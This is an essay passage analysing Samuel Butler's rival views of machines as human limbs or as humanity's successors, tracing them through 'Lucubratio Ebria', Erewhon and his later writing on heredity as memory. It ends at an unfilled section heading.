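where $w_n(x)$ is the shape of mode $n$ along the rod and $a_n(t)$ is an oscillation that dies away. Each shape has points where the rod stays still. A blow at one of these points does not excite that mode, while a blow where the mode swings widest excites it most. The mixture of modes therefore depends on where the blow falls, and receptors in the hand can pick up the difference. When the researchers secretly gave people a rod that was half foam, they could not locate contacts on the foam half.

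In *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, Longo and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to a square board, on which people located touches in both dimensions well above chance.

It is less clear that the brain treats the tool as part of the hand. *Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch* (2024) found almost identical patterns of brain rhythms when people located touches on a hand and on a tool. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer had already objected to earlier work of this kind, arguing that signals from a held stick reach the brain through receptors in the hand, so similar processing would be expected anyway. They also cite brain scans of London litter-pickers and of 32 people with artificial limbs, whose brain activity distinguished the tool or prosthesis from a hand more sharply than that of people without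 their experience. But the scans recorded responses to the sight of tools and hands, and the brain may respond differently during movement.

At most, these experiments support what Butler says about the spade. They depend on a hand-held tool, and the measured changes in movement last for minutes. A railway passenger does not steer the train or feel contacts along its length as people feel them along a rod. But the lack of such effects would not refute Butler, because his claim was about what people can do, and a train lets a passenger cover forty miles in an hour whether or not it changes his brain's model of his legs.

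The nearest thing to an experiment on hired labour involves brain-damaged patients who, unlike a coachman's employer, mistake another person's arm for their own. *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb* discusses this condition. Francesca Garbarini and colleagues reported in 2015 on four such patients, each with a paralysed arm. After watching the examiner use a tool, the patients judged the middle of their own forearm to be nearer the hand than before, but only when the examiner's arm was positioned so that they mistook it for their own.

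### The train and the steamship

A railway train clearly gives a passenger an added power, which is why Butler calls it a "seven-leagued foot", after the fairy-tale boots. Whether the passenger controls it is much less clear. He chooses whether to board, but after that he has less control over the train than over his umbrella. He also gets into the train, rather than attaching it to himself as he does his spectacles.

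If a limb must move as its owner wills, then the train is a limb of the driver, or of the company whose orders he follows, and the five hundred people Butler calls its owners are only passengers. Butler also suggests this in a later note, where he writes that even a locomotive, which seems entirely separate from the body, must from time to time "kiss the soil of the human body" to stay in working order. He means that someone must handle it, which passengers don't do.

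If control means only that people can use the train for their own purposes, all five hundred passengers control it. But they can share it only because they already want to go the same way. Two people who shared an arm but disagreed about what to do with it could not both have their way. In *The Machines*, Butler jokes that the train gives "community of limbs" to those who have enough "community of soul" to own the money for the fare, which may be all they have in common. They also don't travel on equal terms. In the *Note-Books*, Butler observes that a train's division into classes separates people as well as keeping them together.

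Butler words the steamship example more carefully. The rich man tacks on to his identity "a portion of one of the P. and O. boats", the liners of the Peninsular and Oriental company. A portion of a boat is a berth for one voyage. The same answer makes sense for the train. No passenger has the whole vehicle as a limb, but each has bought a share of what it does.

But this answer changes a limb from something a person operates to a service a person can buy. The passenger cannot turn the ship round or lay it aside in mid-ocean. He holds a claim on a company, which might cancel the sailing or go bankrupt, whereas he can use his legs without a contract.

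### The coachman

Butler gives the "really well-developed specimen of the race" a large box upon wheels (a carriage), two horses and a coachman. He does not comment on including a person in the list.

The idea that one man can be another's tool is ancient. In *Is AI a tool or are you?*, Hilarius Bookbinder quotes a passage from Aristotle's *Politics* that calls the rudder the helmsman's lifeless tool and the look-out man a living one. Aristotle was leading up to a defence of slavery, whereas Butler's coachman presumably works for wages and can leave.

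A coachman's master decides where to go, but the coachman decides how fast to take a corner, when to rest the horses and what to do about a cart in the road. The less direction he needs, the more useful he is. This also makes him an agent, someone who chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little direction at each step, so it is harder to count him as his master's limb. The same difficulty arises with AI systems that act for a user. The coachman may also have goals of his own, such as making money on the oats, and his master may be able to win him back with higher wages. An arm can fail its owner through cramp or paralysis, but it has no motive for doing so.

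Laying a coachman aside also differs from putting away an umbrella, because the coachman loses his living. And he has added limbs of his own. He holds the reins, so if control makes something a limb, the horses are more directly his limbs than his master's.

Butler's books contain two possible replies. *The Machines*, a treatise that takes the successor view, argues that an engine driver has no more will than the engine. He obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, and without these he would stop, just as the engine would stop without coal and water. On this account, the coachman can be a limb despite having a will, because his wages determine what he does. But the master's desires have causes too, so if a will that has causes does not count, the master has no will for a limb to carry out.

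The other reply is better, although it comes from Butler's later thought. In the *Note-Books* he describes the ligaments of the feet and the valves of the blood vessels as the work of individual cells "who saw a want" and felt that they could supply it. If the body's organs are made up of small agents, being an agent does not stop the coachman from being a limb. But few biologists would accept that cells see wants, and Butler had not claimed this in 1865.

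Butler also writes in the *Note-Books* that a man who uses another for his own ends makes him "a machine in use". By Butler's strict definition, something is a tool only while it is being used, so the coachman would be his master's limb only while he is driving. This is easier to defend than the claim in the essay, because it counts the man's service as the limb rather than the man himself, just as the passenger acquires a portion of the ship's work without acquiring the ship.

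### Men reckoned by horse-power

Butler counts hired men and paid passages on ships as limbs, so he can treat money as a means of growing them. If machines and servants are parts of the body, a description of someone's body must include them, and how many he can have depends largely on his money. Since naturalists class living things by their physical organisation, Butler concludes that the principal varieties of mankind are now the rich and the poor, rather than the peoples whom naturalists usually listed. The rich man can sail for England, while "an invisible fatality" stops a poor man's legs at certain limits.

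Butler compares the rich man to Gyges, one of the hundred-handed giants of Greek myth, and calls the Rothschild banking family "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". He proposes to measure such a man by his horse-power, the number of foot-pounds he has enough money to set in motion. A foot-pound is the work needed to lift one pound by one foot, and one horse-power is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute.

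Butler contrasts a man whose will commands a thousand horses with a man who commands one. One horse-power can lift nearly 15 tons by a foot every minute. Work that takes the first man an hour would take the second a thousand hours, or a hundred ten-hour working days. A labourer working steadily with his own muscles produces roughly a tenth of a horse-power, so the man with a thousand horse-power commands about as much power as ten thousand labourers.

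Measuring limbs by horse-power leaves out most of Butler's own list, since spectacles, umbrellas and watches have practically none. The telegraph also needs very little, yet *The Machines* credits it with much of the superiority of leading bankers and merchants, who can speak across the country "in a second of time". *The Machines* classes men by horse-power but names the classes after the number of limbs a man can command at any moment, which is a different quantity.

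The word "varieties" is a larger problem. Butler is right that wealth makes a great difference to what people can do, but it does not divide them into varieties in Darwin's sense, because those differ by inheritance. A fantail pigeon remains a fantail for life, while a rich man can become poor overnight. Butler half admits this when he suggests that instead of calling a man hard up, we should say that "his organisation is at a low ebb". Rich parents do leave money to their children, but they do so by law, not by breeding, and could leave it to a hospital instead.

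Butler then says that he is dealing with "physical organisations only", and that he does not claim the thousand-horse man is better than the one-horse man, only more highly organised. Naturalists called an animal highly organised when its body had many parts specialised for different work. In that sense a bee is more highly organised than a jellyfish without being morally better, and a man who owns a thousand horse-power may likewise be a bad man.

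Butler says that will, truth and endurance are also part of a man, and may have a power equal to all the horse-power they can influence. His example is Richard Cobden, who helped persuade Parliament to repeal the duties on imported corn in 1846. Cobden had neglected his own business so badly that supporters had to raise money to rescue him. The example weakens the argument from wealth more than Butler admits, because a man who can persuade thousands to act gains the use of their limbs without paying for them.

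Butler ranks peoples by their implements without this reservation. But if having fewer added limbs does not make a poor Englishman a worse man, it cannot make anyone else less human.

### How much of the passage is a joke

Butler gives several signs that he is not entirely serious. He says that people respect the rich because they recognise a superior organism, and that nobody should suspect an unworthy motive. He then compares this respect to the "affectionate reverence which a dog feels for man" and remarks that people often show it in a similar way, in effect calling them fawning. He admits he would hardly like to commit himself "irrecoverably" to these sentiments. He also claims "strictly scientific accuracy" for his remarks about the Rothschilds, and wants the scientific leaders of the day to recognise the thousand-horse man's rank.

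These signs mostly concern the admiration for wealth and the scientific language Butler uses to dignify it. The claim that money extends what a person can do is plainly true, and it follows from what he had already said about the plough and the ship. Butler presents the limb view as the correction of a mistake and gives no hint that he wants readers to abandon it, though one could still read the Rothschilds as a reductio ad absurdum, meant to show that property is not part of the body.

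In *Erewhon*, Butler kept most of the passage but made it broader. In the new version, matter clogs the souls of the poor as treacle sticks to the wings of a fly, and only millionaires have the full complement of limbs. He also attributed the passage to a fictional writer, so he no longer had to vouch for any of it. He was probably serious about the power of money and mocking the reverence for it.

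### Kapp and Marx on tools as organs

Two German writers soon made similar comparisons, and they could have done so without Butler's influence. The comparison between tools and organs was already old. The Greek word *organon* could mean a tool or a part of the body.

In *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877), the geographer Ernst Kapp argued that people project the form and working of their organs into their tools, at first without knowing it. In his account, a hammer copies the forearm and fist, a hook copies a bent finger, and a bowl copies the hollow of the hand. He also compared railways to blood vessels and the telegraph to nerves. *Erewhon* (1872) comes close to this idea in its description of a spade as an additional bone and an iron hand.

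But Butler counts a machine as a limb if it gives people new powers, even if it resembles no organ. His limbs include the umbrella, which looks like no part of the human body, and the wheel, which turns as no part of the body does. Kapp has to find an organ that each of them copies. Unlike Kapp, Butler also thinks inventors add these limbs by conscious forethought.

In a footnote to *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that Darwin had interested people in how the organs of plants and animals formed, and suggested that the history of man's productive organs deserved equal attention. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that man annexes things in nature to his own bodily organs, and so adds to his stature in spite of the Bible. Butler reversed the same verse, about adding a cubit to one's stature, in *Erewhon*. Both men knew Darwin and the Gospel of Matthew, but neither is likely to have borrowed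 from the other. *Capital* had no English translation until 1887, and Butler's article appeared unsigned in a Christchurch newspaper.

Marx and Butler differ over whose organs machines are. Marx treats them as the organs of people living in society, and the material basis of its organisation. Butler gives each limb to whoever can pay for it, so a mill owner with a thousand horse-power would count the mill among his limbs, presumably along with the people working in it. Marx described the factory from the worker's position, where the machinery runs independently of the worker, who becomes its living appendage. The mill may well be the owner's limb, but the worker's position is much closer to what Cellarius had predicted for everyone.

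## The two views set against each other in Erewhon

In *Erewhon* Butler gives the two views to two unnamed rival authors. The narrator, a young sheep-farmer, finds a hidden country where public policy has held technology at roughly the level of late medieval Europe, according to *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (Atmore, 2014). A scholar there gives him the old treatise that turned the country against machinery. He translates it over three chapters and then reports the only serious attempt to answer it. The anti-machine writer holds the successor view, which Butler expanded from his 1863 letter, and the defender of machines holds the limb view, which Butler took from his 1865 essay.

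| | Successor view | Limb view |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | Machines, as a new kingdom of life | Human beings, who add limbs outside their bodies |
| Who selects | People, who keep the machines that serve them best | Natural selection, in the essay; people in search of an advantage, in *Erewhon* |
| Who depends on whom | Machines need people to feed, repair and breed them; people would starve without machines | A limb needs an owner to use it; people without added limbs would hardly be human |
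| Who directs | People now, machines later | The limb's owner |
| What lies ahead | People live as the machines' domestic animals | People gain more limbs, the rich most of all, and their natural bodies may wither |
| What to do | Destroy every machine (1863), or those of the last 300 years (*Erewhon*) | Keep the machines and go on adding to them |

### Which is part of which

In both views, people and machines need each other. In the letter of 1863, Butler asks what would happen if every animal in Britain except man died and all dealings with foreign countries stopped. He says the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be as badly off or worse if mankind disappeared. In the limb view, a spade lies idle until somebody picks it up, and Butler denies in the essay that a race without implements would be human.

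The two writers disagree about whether machines are part of people or people are part of machines. The anti-machine writer considers the objection that machines cannot breed, and replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble-bee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, he argues, and people are part of the reproductive system of machines in the same way. He adds that a complicated machine is "a city or society", because different makers produce its different parts. People mistake it for an individual, he says, because they have given it a name and because they think of their own limbs, which all spring from "a single centre of reproductive action".

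This could have given him a neat objection to the limb view. A man's arm grew with the rest of him and his spade came from a smithy, so the spade is no part of him. But the anti-machine writer cannot use that objection, because he has just called it unscientific to assume that all reproduction starts from one centre. He even doubts that the body is a single thing. Man is "such a hive and swarm of parasites", as Butler, in *The Book of the Machines*, has him put it, that the body may be more theirs than his. Perhaps man will become a parasite himself, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". (Ants keep aphids rather as people keep cows, and stroke them to obtain a sweet liquid. In Butler's phrase the aphid does the stroking.)

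Atmore rightly identifies the difficulty of saying where humanity ends and machinery begins as the crux of both arguments. He also credits the defender with exposing a category mistake, on the ground that machines never have been and never will be separate from humanity. But the defender only asserts that a machine is "merely a supplementary limb" and gives no reason why it must remain one. His opponent also recognizes that humans and machines are connected, since he treats people as organs of the machines.

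The mutual dependence of humans and machines is consistent with both views, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Erewhon calls the bee part of the clover's reproductive system, but one could equally call the clover part of the bee's food supply.

### The defender's answer

The defender's answer takes up about four pages of chapter 25, which Fineman (1999), in *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*, transcribes in full. The defender opens with the machinate mammal, whose limbs lie about the world detached from him, and then makes the new claim that people do not use their own limbs "other than as machines" and that a leg is "only a much better wooden leg than any one can manufacture".

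In 1865 Butler compared machines to limbs, and here he also compares limbs to machines. This helps the defender answer anyone who says that a leg and a machine are different kinds of thing. But it also helps his opponent, because if a leg can be both a machine and alive, we can't conclude that an engine is lifeless just because it is a machine.

The defender's remark that the lower animals keep all their limbs at home is weaker, because a nest is as detached from its owner as an umbrella is. His opponent had already mentioned that the hen makes her eggshell inside her and her nest outside, and had said that the nest is no more a machine than the shell. The defender draws a better distinction when he discusses the man with the spade, which is that people add their limbs by forethought.

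Much of the rest is the essay of 1865, with these main changes:

| | The essay of 1865 | The defender in *Erewhon* |
|---|---|---|
| The first stick | "A wise monkey" learns to carry it | Its earliest use is "accidental" |
| Upright posture, the hand, the bee | Butler argues from each at some length | He omits them |
| How inventions reach later generations | They descend "with modifications" | Civilisation and mechanical progress develop each other |
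| The ranking of peoples | Aboriginal Australians, the Chinese and the English | Only a remark that "savage races" honour the owner of a gun |
| The umbrella | "Seems designed" to protect clothes or lungs | "Is designed" to protect clothes or skins |
| Small belongings | Watch, knife, pencil case, pocket-book, spectacles | Pocket-book and "see-engines" |
| The rich man's transport | A portion of a P. and O. boat | A special train |
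| The richest men | The Rothschilds | "Our leading bankers and merchants" |
| The moral worth of the rich | Butler does not claim that they are better | By general feeling, "those who are worth most are the worthiest" |
| The spade as an added bone, the wooden leg, the fear of bodily decline | Absent | New |

Several of these changes merely suit the setting, since Erewhon has no Rothschilds or P. and O. Butler probably removed the watch for the same reason, as the Erewhonians are horrified by the narrator's watch and the anti-machine writer uses watches as an example of how machines evolve.

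The defender changes the argument when he changes the passage about the rich. He drops Butler's reservation about physical organisation and the reference to Cobden. He also shifts from what rich men can do to what they are worth, which makes him easier to laugh at and his case easier to dismiss.

Butler almost certainly had a copy or draft of "Lucubratio Ebria" beside him when he wrote these pages of Erewhon, and presumably lost it afterwards. Both texts use the same words, in the same order, for the box upon wheels, the two horses and the coachman, and for the belongings that matter more to a man than "a good deal of his hair". In the preface of 1901, Butler named his missing second article as the basis of these pages, so the match also makes it very likely that he meant "Lucubratio Ebria".

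### Soul and mechanism

The defender's one serious fear about machines has no counterpart in the essay. In the chapter as Fineman gives it, he worries that machines will "so equalise men's powers" that competition becomes less severe. Many people "of inferior physique" would then "escape detection" and pass their weakness on to their descendants. Eventually the whole body might become "purely rudimentary", and man would be "nothing but soul and mechanism".

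The first part of this follows from natural selection. A short-sighted hunter catches less and may die young, but spectacles let him live as long as his neighbours and have as many children, some of whom inherit his poor sight. If everybody can get spectacles, short-sighted people no longer have fewer children, and poor sight can become more common over many generations.

More than that has to happen for the body to become rudimentary. Inherited faults can accumulate in an organ that no longer matters, and selection may also favour animals that put fewer resources into growing it. Some fish in dark caves have lost their eyes, and biologists still argue over how much each process contributed. Butler also had disuse in mind. Earlier in the chapter, an Erewhonian is delighted to find a shrunken knob on the narrator's tobacco pipe, the same example Butler had used in 1863. The defender fears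 that the human body will end up like the knob.

Other people in Britain had the same fear while Butler was working on the novel. W. R. Greg argued in 1868 that civilisation had largely stopped natural selection from working on human beings, and Darwin took up the question in *The Descent of Man*, with vaccination as one of his examples. Butler may have met the idea in that debate or reached it himself from the *Origin*. It suits Erewhon, which Atmore describes as a country that treats illness as a crime, discourages the sick from breeding, and sentences a man with tuberculosis to hard labour for life.

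The defender's warning that machines will make people's powers equal does not fit well with the rest of his case, since he soon explains that only millionaires have all the limbs a man can have. Both statements could be true if machines replaced one difference between people with another. A man who works a crane does not need a strong back, but he or his employer needs the money to buy the crane. Competition would then depend more on money and less on strength. Weak backs might still become more common, but competition would not become less severe overall, contrary to the defender's prediction.

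It is also hard to see why a believer in the limb view should object to a man exchanging flesh for machinery. If a natural leg is a well-made wooden one, his limbs are still limbs, only made of a different material. The defender seems to object because what remained of man would be "an intelligent but passionless principle of mechanical action". People would then lose their feelings, which Butler had grouped with flesh and blood in 1865.

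Butler had already imagined a creature without passions in his letter of 1863, where he gave the machines of the future minds "in a state of perpetual calm", free from jealousy, avarice and ambition. The worst outcome of the limb view therefore closely resembles the creature that the successor view expects, though Cellarius would call it our replacement and the defender would call it our descendant. The two futures differ for ordinary human beings, whom Cellarius's machines keep as servants and who no longer exist in the defender's future.

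### How the servant becomes the master

Butler wrote in The Press in 1865 that human institutions and the mechanical sciences "have made us what we are." He meant this to support the limb view. In *Erewhon*, he gives the same idea to the anti-machine writer, who says that machines "act upon man and make him man" as much as man has made the machines.

The anti-machine writer first raises the objection that man must always be the master, because people build machines that are useful and scrap those that are not. He answers that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. People have used steam to support a larger population, and suddenly giving it up would be like doubling their numbers without any more food. If they lost all their machines, they would be "extinct in six weeks", a phrase Atmore quotes. They therefore have to keep the machines supplied and in repair. The writer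 counts stokers, colliers, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships as an "army of servants" that the machines already employ.

Competition strengthens the machines' hold on people, because a manufacturer whose machines are worse than his neighbours' loses business to them, so all of them have to keep improving their machines. People still choose which engine to build, but they suffer for any choice that does not improve it. According to the writer, many people are content with this prospect. They argue that most of mankind will accept any arrangement that brings "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate". They expect bondage to come "noiselessly", with no clash between the desires of people and machines. The writer replies that he has nothing in common with anyone who can argue this way.

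The defender does not answer the argument that dependence turns the servant into the master, but the limb view provides a partial answer. People would die within minutes without their hearts, yet nobody concludes that the heart is their master. If machines are organs, people would naturally be unable to live without them. Looking after machines does not prove servitude either, since people also feed and wash their own bodies. The anti-machine writer says that air is hardly more necessary to animal life than machines are to civilisation, but this comparison weakens his argument, because air does not rule anyone. A master must be able to withhold what others need and have its own purpose in doing so.

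The writer does try to show that machines can withhold their services. He says they "will only serve on condition of being served", and that a neglected engine refuses to work or destroys itself and everyone near it. Atmore points out that this contradicts the writer's later argument that neither men nor engines have free will. The writer could reply that a workman's strike also has causes. But if that makes a strike no different from a breakdown, it is hard to say what he means by a master.

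His better evidence is the governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed without anyone's help. But self-regulation alone does not make an organ independent. The heart adjusts its own beat for a lifetime without acquiring aims that differ from its owner's. The limb view would be in doubt only if machines came to regulate their purposes as well as their speed.

The limb view has more difficulty with the stokers, because a man who shovels coal into a ship's furnace is not looking after his own limb. On this view the engine is part of the shipowner's body, so the stoker serves the shipowner, and his bondage is to another person. That is often accurate, but it assumes that the shipowner directs his limbs, and he may have little choice if he must buy better engines or go bankrupt. The anti-machine writer in *The Machines* raises this question after arguing that an engine driver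 obeys his masters for food and warmth. He asks whether there is "no spontaneity on the part of those who drive the driver". The narrator finds the argument that follows obscure and leaves it out.

The limb view has no good answer to the point about competition, which requires only that people cannot risk falling behind one another, not that machines have wills. The defender half concedes the point when he says that "the prospect of advantage" has kept mechanical progress going since the first stick. Butler began "Lucubratio Ebria" by contrasting animals, whose limbs changed without their consent, with human beings, who choose theirs. If competition determines which limbs people must add, each inventor may still use forethought, but mankind as a whole has about as little control over its development as animals had over theirs.

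### Who wins

The Erewhonians decide that the anti-machine writer has the better argument, and they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that limit after several years of arguing over a washerwoman's mangle. The writer had asked for 300 years and would have preferred 500. Cellarius had wanted to destroy every machine, but the Erewhonian writer could hardly ask for that, because he thinks people would die within weeks without any machines.

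This verdict does not necessarily reflect Butler's own view. He needed it for the plot, because a country without machinery must have some reason for giving it up, and the judges belong to a society that imprisons people for being ill. The narrator says in a footnote that he does not believe the winner's theory, but he is a comic figure and no more reliable a guide to Butler's views than the Erewhonians are.

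The winner's closing appeal counts more heavily against reading him as Butler's spokesman. He says that the idea of anything surpassing his race horrifies him as much as the idea that his ancestors were ever "other than human beings". If he believed that of even one ancestor a million years ago, he would lose all self-respect. Butler did believe it, and in 1865 he had written cheerfully about our "semi-simious ancestry". The appeal also fits poorly with the winner's own treatise. In *The Book of the Machines*, he begins with a hot and lifeless earth on which consciousness later appeared, then uses evolution to argue that machines may become conscious too.

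Butler treats the defender no better, since his argument ends in praise of millionaires. Both men make a serious case but finish it foolishly. The defender speaks last, but he gets only a few pages, while his opponent gets most of three chapters. This may show only that Butler had more material for the successor view, which he had already expanded once for the London paper. In 1901 Butler wrote that there was "no central idea underlying *Erewhon*", so there is little reason to expect one in the outcome of this debate.

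In "Lucubratio Ebria" Butler had called the successor view a mistake, but nobody in *Erewhon* says anything so definite in support of the limb view. This omission may be better evidence of his opinion than the verdict is. By the time of the novel, he either no longer thought that the limb view refuted the successor view or no longer cared to claim that it did.

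## From machines as limbs to limbs as machines

After *Erewhon*, Butler wrote *The Fair Haven* (1873), a mock defence of the Gospel miracles, and then went back to machines. Butler (1910), in *Unconscious Memory*, recalls that he now set out to see "not only machines as limbs, but also limbs as machines". (He first published the book in 1880. The edition of 1910 has an introduction by Marcus Hartog, a zoologist who admired him.)

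The defender in *Erewhon* had already likened limbs to tools by calling a leg a better kind of wooden leg. Butler now went further. A wooden leg has a maker, so he asked who had made the natural one, and answered that its owner had. He at once felt more confident, because people already called a limb an "organ", a word that had once meant a tool, and he thought the usage could not have spread unless the idea agreed with common sense. But the word is weak evidence, because Greek speakers may only have noticed that hands and tools both do work, just as English speakers call the bottom of a mountain its foot without thinking it is a limb.

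### Habit, ancestors and memory

If people made their own limbs, they did it without knowing, and Butler had to explain how. He set out his answer in a letter of 18 February 1876 to Thomas William Gale Butler, a friend from art school who was no relation. Festing Jones calls the letter the first tentative sketch of the theory, though Butler had filled thirty pages with notes for it earlier that month.

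The letter begins with skills that people learn with difficulty and then perform almost without noticing. Butler orders them from those that take the most attention to those that take the least: playing a difficult piece of music, writing, reading, talking and walking. He then extends the list to breathing, the heartbeat and digestion, which nobody remembers learning. He concludes that we do things unconsciously only when we know how to do them exceedingly well and have practised them for a long time.

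A baby in the womb grows eyes without noticing. By Butler's rule, it must have done this many times before and knows how so well that it is unaware of doing it. He writes that it grows because it wants to, "on a balance of considerations", and compares it to a man who goes into the City of London to buy railway shares. It got its practice when it was last a fertilised egg, in the lives of its parents and ancestors. He thinks one repetition adds almost nothing to the skill, but 20,000 add a great deal.

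A person can hardly acquire a habit through somebody else's practice, so Butler needed the baby and its ancestors to be one person. In *Unconscious Memory* he says that he reread Bishop Joseph Butler on personal identity. A man of eighty considers himself the same person he was at six months old, although little of the baby's matter is left in him. An unbroken life connects the two. But the baby's life is also continuous with its parents' lives, so it could tell them at birth, "I was you only a few months ago." The same argument applies to earlier generations, and Butler follows it back to the first living cell.

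Heredity then becomes a kind of memory. In the letter, Butler calls the first creature that could reproduce itself $A$. Its offspring $A'$ is the same creature with one more lifetime of experience, and after $n$ generations it has become $A^{(n)}$, which might be a man. Each time, it starts as a single cell and repeats its old performances in order. It goes by rote through its tadpole stage, then its "fish trick", then the growth of its arms and legs. Whatever it has practised longest comes most easily, so a newborn breathes with little trouble but finds speech and standing upright harder, because the creature learned them more recently. Consciousness appears only when the creature's surroundings are new enough to puzzle it.

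Butler infers that unconscious actions have had long practice, but his example of pianists shows only that long practice can make an action unconscious. He answers that growing an eye is too difficult to do by a fluke. Darwin, however, had proposed natural selection to explain such results without anyone's skill, and Butler still accepted it in 1876. The letter attributes the differences between one generation and the next to natural selection and the struggle for existence.

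If continuity makes a child the same person as its mother, as the argument about identity holds, it also makes her two children the same person as each other, even when one is asleep and the other awake. Butler accepted this and planned to show that "we are all one animal". But then a boy should inherit what his cousin learned in piano lessons as readily as what his grandmother learned in hers. The theory needs some physical trace that passes from parent to child, and calling them one person does not supply it.

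### *Life and Habit*

Butler published *Life and Habit* on 4 December 1877, with the date 1878 on the title page. He later reduced it to four principles: parent and offspring are one personality; the offspring remembers some of what it did when it was its forefathers; this memory lies dormant until the circumstances associated with it return; and the offspring then acts on the memory without being aware of it.

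The idea of dormant memory explains the most. In Butler's account, a boy grows no beard until his body reaches the state in which his ancestors grew theirs, much as a smell can bring back the memory of a forgotten room. Butler also used memory to explain why hybrids are often sterile and why animals decay in old age. He thought hybrids were sterile because the memories from their two parents conflict, and that animals decay because their ancestors had offspring while still fairly young and so passed on no memory of old age. This last explanation is close to a modern one. Peter Medawar argued in the early 1950s, without appealing to memory, that natural selection does little to remove faults that appear late in life, because by then most animals have already bred or died.

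In an 1882 lecture quoted in the *Note-Books*, Butler asked why hens lay eggs while a clergyman and his wife produce a baby that takes 23 years to become another clergyman. He claimed only to have shown that heredity and memory are the same thing, which would leave one fewer unknown, and not to know why anything can remember at all. This would be a real advance only if the two are the same. In that case, a skill that parents practise hard should come more easily to their children, which experimenters can test.

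While writing the book, Butler hoped it would be a welcome addition to Darwinism. In the autumn of 1877, when he had written most of it, he read an attack on natural selection by the biologist St George Mivart and went back to the *Origin of Species*. There Darwin said it would be "a serious error" to suppose that most instincts began as habits and were then inherited. Butler also found that Lamarck had held the theory before him. He had thought of Lamarck as a long-discredited charlatan, and he calls the discovery "a serious scare". After a few days he decided Lamarck had been right. He cut the phrases that did not fit a purposive view of evolution and wrote five closing chapters by early November, several of them against Darwin.

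### Forethought for moles

"Lucubratio Ebria" starts from the claim that no animal ever modified its own limbs by forethought, which Butler later denied. On his new account, the mole's ancestors wanted to dig, their feet broadened a little with use, and each generation remembered what the last had done. The forefoot is then a spade that moles made over countless lifetimes and keep attached to their bodies, while a man can get a spade from a smith in an afternoon. Animal organs and human tools both develop when a creature feels a want, makes do with what it has and keeps what works.

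Butler had given up the sentence of 1865, because he now credited living beings with forethought. His unborn baby weighs up considerations, and in a note on design he writes that a living being "feels a want and forecasts for its gratification". This is hard to reconcile with the essay, even if the moles wanted to dig but never planned a broad foot. Butler allows something like that in *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887), his last book on evolution, where he says that cunning need not mean conscious attention to every detail.

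Butler also gave up his contrast between human beings and other animals. In "Lucubratio Ebria", the machinate mammal was new because it chose its limbs. If every animal has made its own organs, then every animal is machinate, and people differ only in making some of theirs outside their bodies.

In the same note on design, Butler writes that memory and heredity preserve experiences and join them together, but "they do not originate". Each new experience is like a raindrop that comes from outside, and memory gathers the drops into a river. So he still needed accidents, as Darwin did. Unlike Darwin, he thought the creature must notice a lucky accident and use it.

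### Purses, stomachs and hammers

In *Luck, or Cunning?* Butler applies the reversal to the boundary between the body and its possessions. The philosopher Antonio Rosmini had called property a kind of extension of the personality into the outside world. Butler adds that the body is also property, to an even greater degree. He describes the stomach as a living purse that holds our means of subsistence, and the purse as a stomach outside the body, holding money that we will turn into food and then into flesh. An amoeba is both user and tool, since it makes a stomach when it needs one by folding itself around its food, and has no stomach once the meal is over.

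The best argument in these chapters comes from a theory that Butler disputes. Several biologists of the 1870s held that only protoplasm, the soft substance of cells, was truly alive. On that theory, most of a bone is dead material that protoplasm has built and uses. Butler replies that if dead material can belong to the body because living matter uses it, a hammer or a spade has a claim as well. He draws up a scale on his opponents' behalf:

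| Degree | How the tool comes about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | Protoplasm builds it inside the body | Bone, skin |
| Second | The body picks it up ready-made, or tears or bites it into shape | A stone to throw |
| Third | The body makes it with tools of the first two degrees | Chipped flint, arrow-heads |
| Fourth | The maker uses tools of the first three degrees, and someone works it by hand | Hammers, spades, hand flour-mills |
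| Fifth | The maker combines many tools, and steam or water may drive the result | Steam engines |

Protoplasm cannot use a hammer directly. Butler says that if somebody put a bare piece of it against a hammer, "it would make a slimy mess and then dry up". It has to work through a hand, and for a steam engine it needs a longer chain of tools.

Butler's biology is dated, since bone is full of living cells that constantly rebuild it. But hair and the ends of fingernails are dead, and everybody counts them as parts of the body, so Butler is right that a lifeless thing can be part of the body. That alone does not make a spade part of the body. Unlike a fingernail, a spade does not grow from its owner, and a neighbour can borrow it and use it in the owner's absence.

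The scale improves on the essay in one way, by allowing for degrees, according to how closely and permanently a thing is connected with living matter. In 1865, Butler counted an umbrella and a share in a steamship equally as limbs. He says in *Luck, or Cunning?* that nobody can draw a sharp line between self and not-self, but that there are enough clear cases on each side to make the distinction worth keeping. He admits that refusing to discuss whether boots are alive is "much the most sensible position to take", provided one never lets the discussion start.

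### Luck against cunning

The book's title contrasts two explanations of how useful organs arise. Butler calls Charles Darwin the apostle of luck, because in Darwin's theory variations occur without regard to what the animal needs. He calls Erasmus Darwin and Lamarck the apostles of cunning, because they relied on effort. Butler argues for cunning with analogies to wealth and cards. He says that a fool may grow rich once, but a family that adds farm to farm over many generations must have worked for it. Similarly, nobody holds six trumps in every hand for a dozen games of whist without a card up his sleeve.

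This misses the role of natural selection. Variations arise by luck, but their survival depends on how well they work. If players could keep their winning hands and deal copies of them to the next table, with a card changed here and there, good hands would become common without anyone cheating.

Butler relied on a more serious argument from the philosopher Herbert Spencer. One animal escapes by speed, another by keen sight and another by cunning. If all of them survive, selection does not seem to increase any one of these powers, and interbreeding dilutes each advantage. This was a real difficulty while naturalists thought that inheritance blended the parents' characters. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, which other botanists made widely known in 1900, showed that parents pass on hereditary factors whole. An advantage can therefore disappear in a large population and reappear undiluted,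 and offspring can combine a gene for speed from one parent with a gene for sight from the other. Ronald Fisher showed mathematically in 1930 that selection can act on many such small differences at once.

Butler's own example points to a third explanation. He quotes a letter to *The Times* of 8 February 1886 about two settlements divided by a road, one German and thrifty, the other Irish and poor. He takes it as obvious that their habits were already producing slight bodily differences that their children would inherit. The letter relies on a national stereotype and contains no evidence about anyone's body. Even if the settlements differed as described, the German children would have grown up on better farms and learnt farming from their parents, so the difference could persist without any bodily inheritance.

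### Hering's lecture and Weismann's objection

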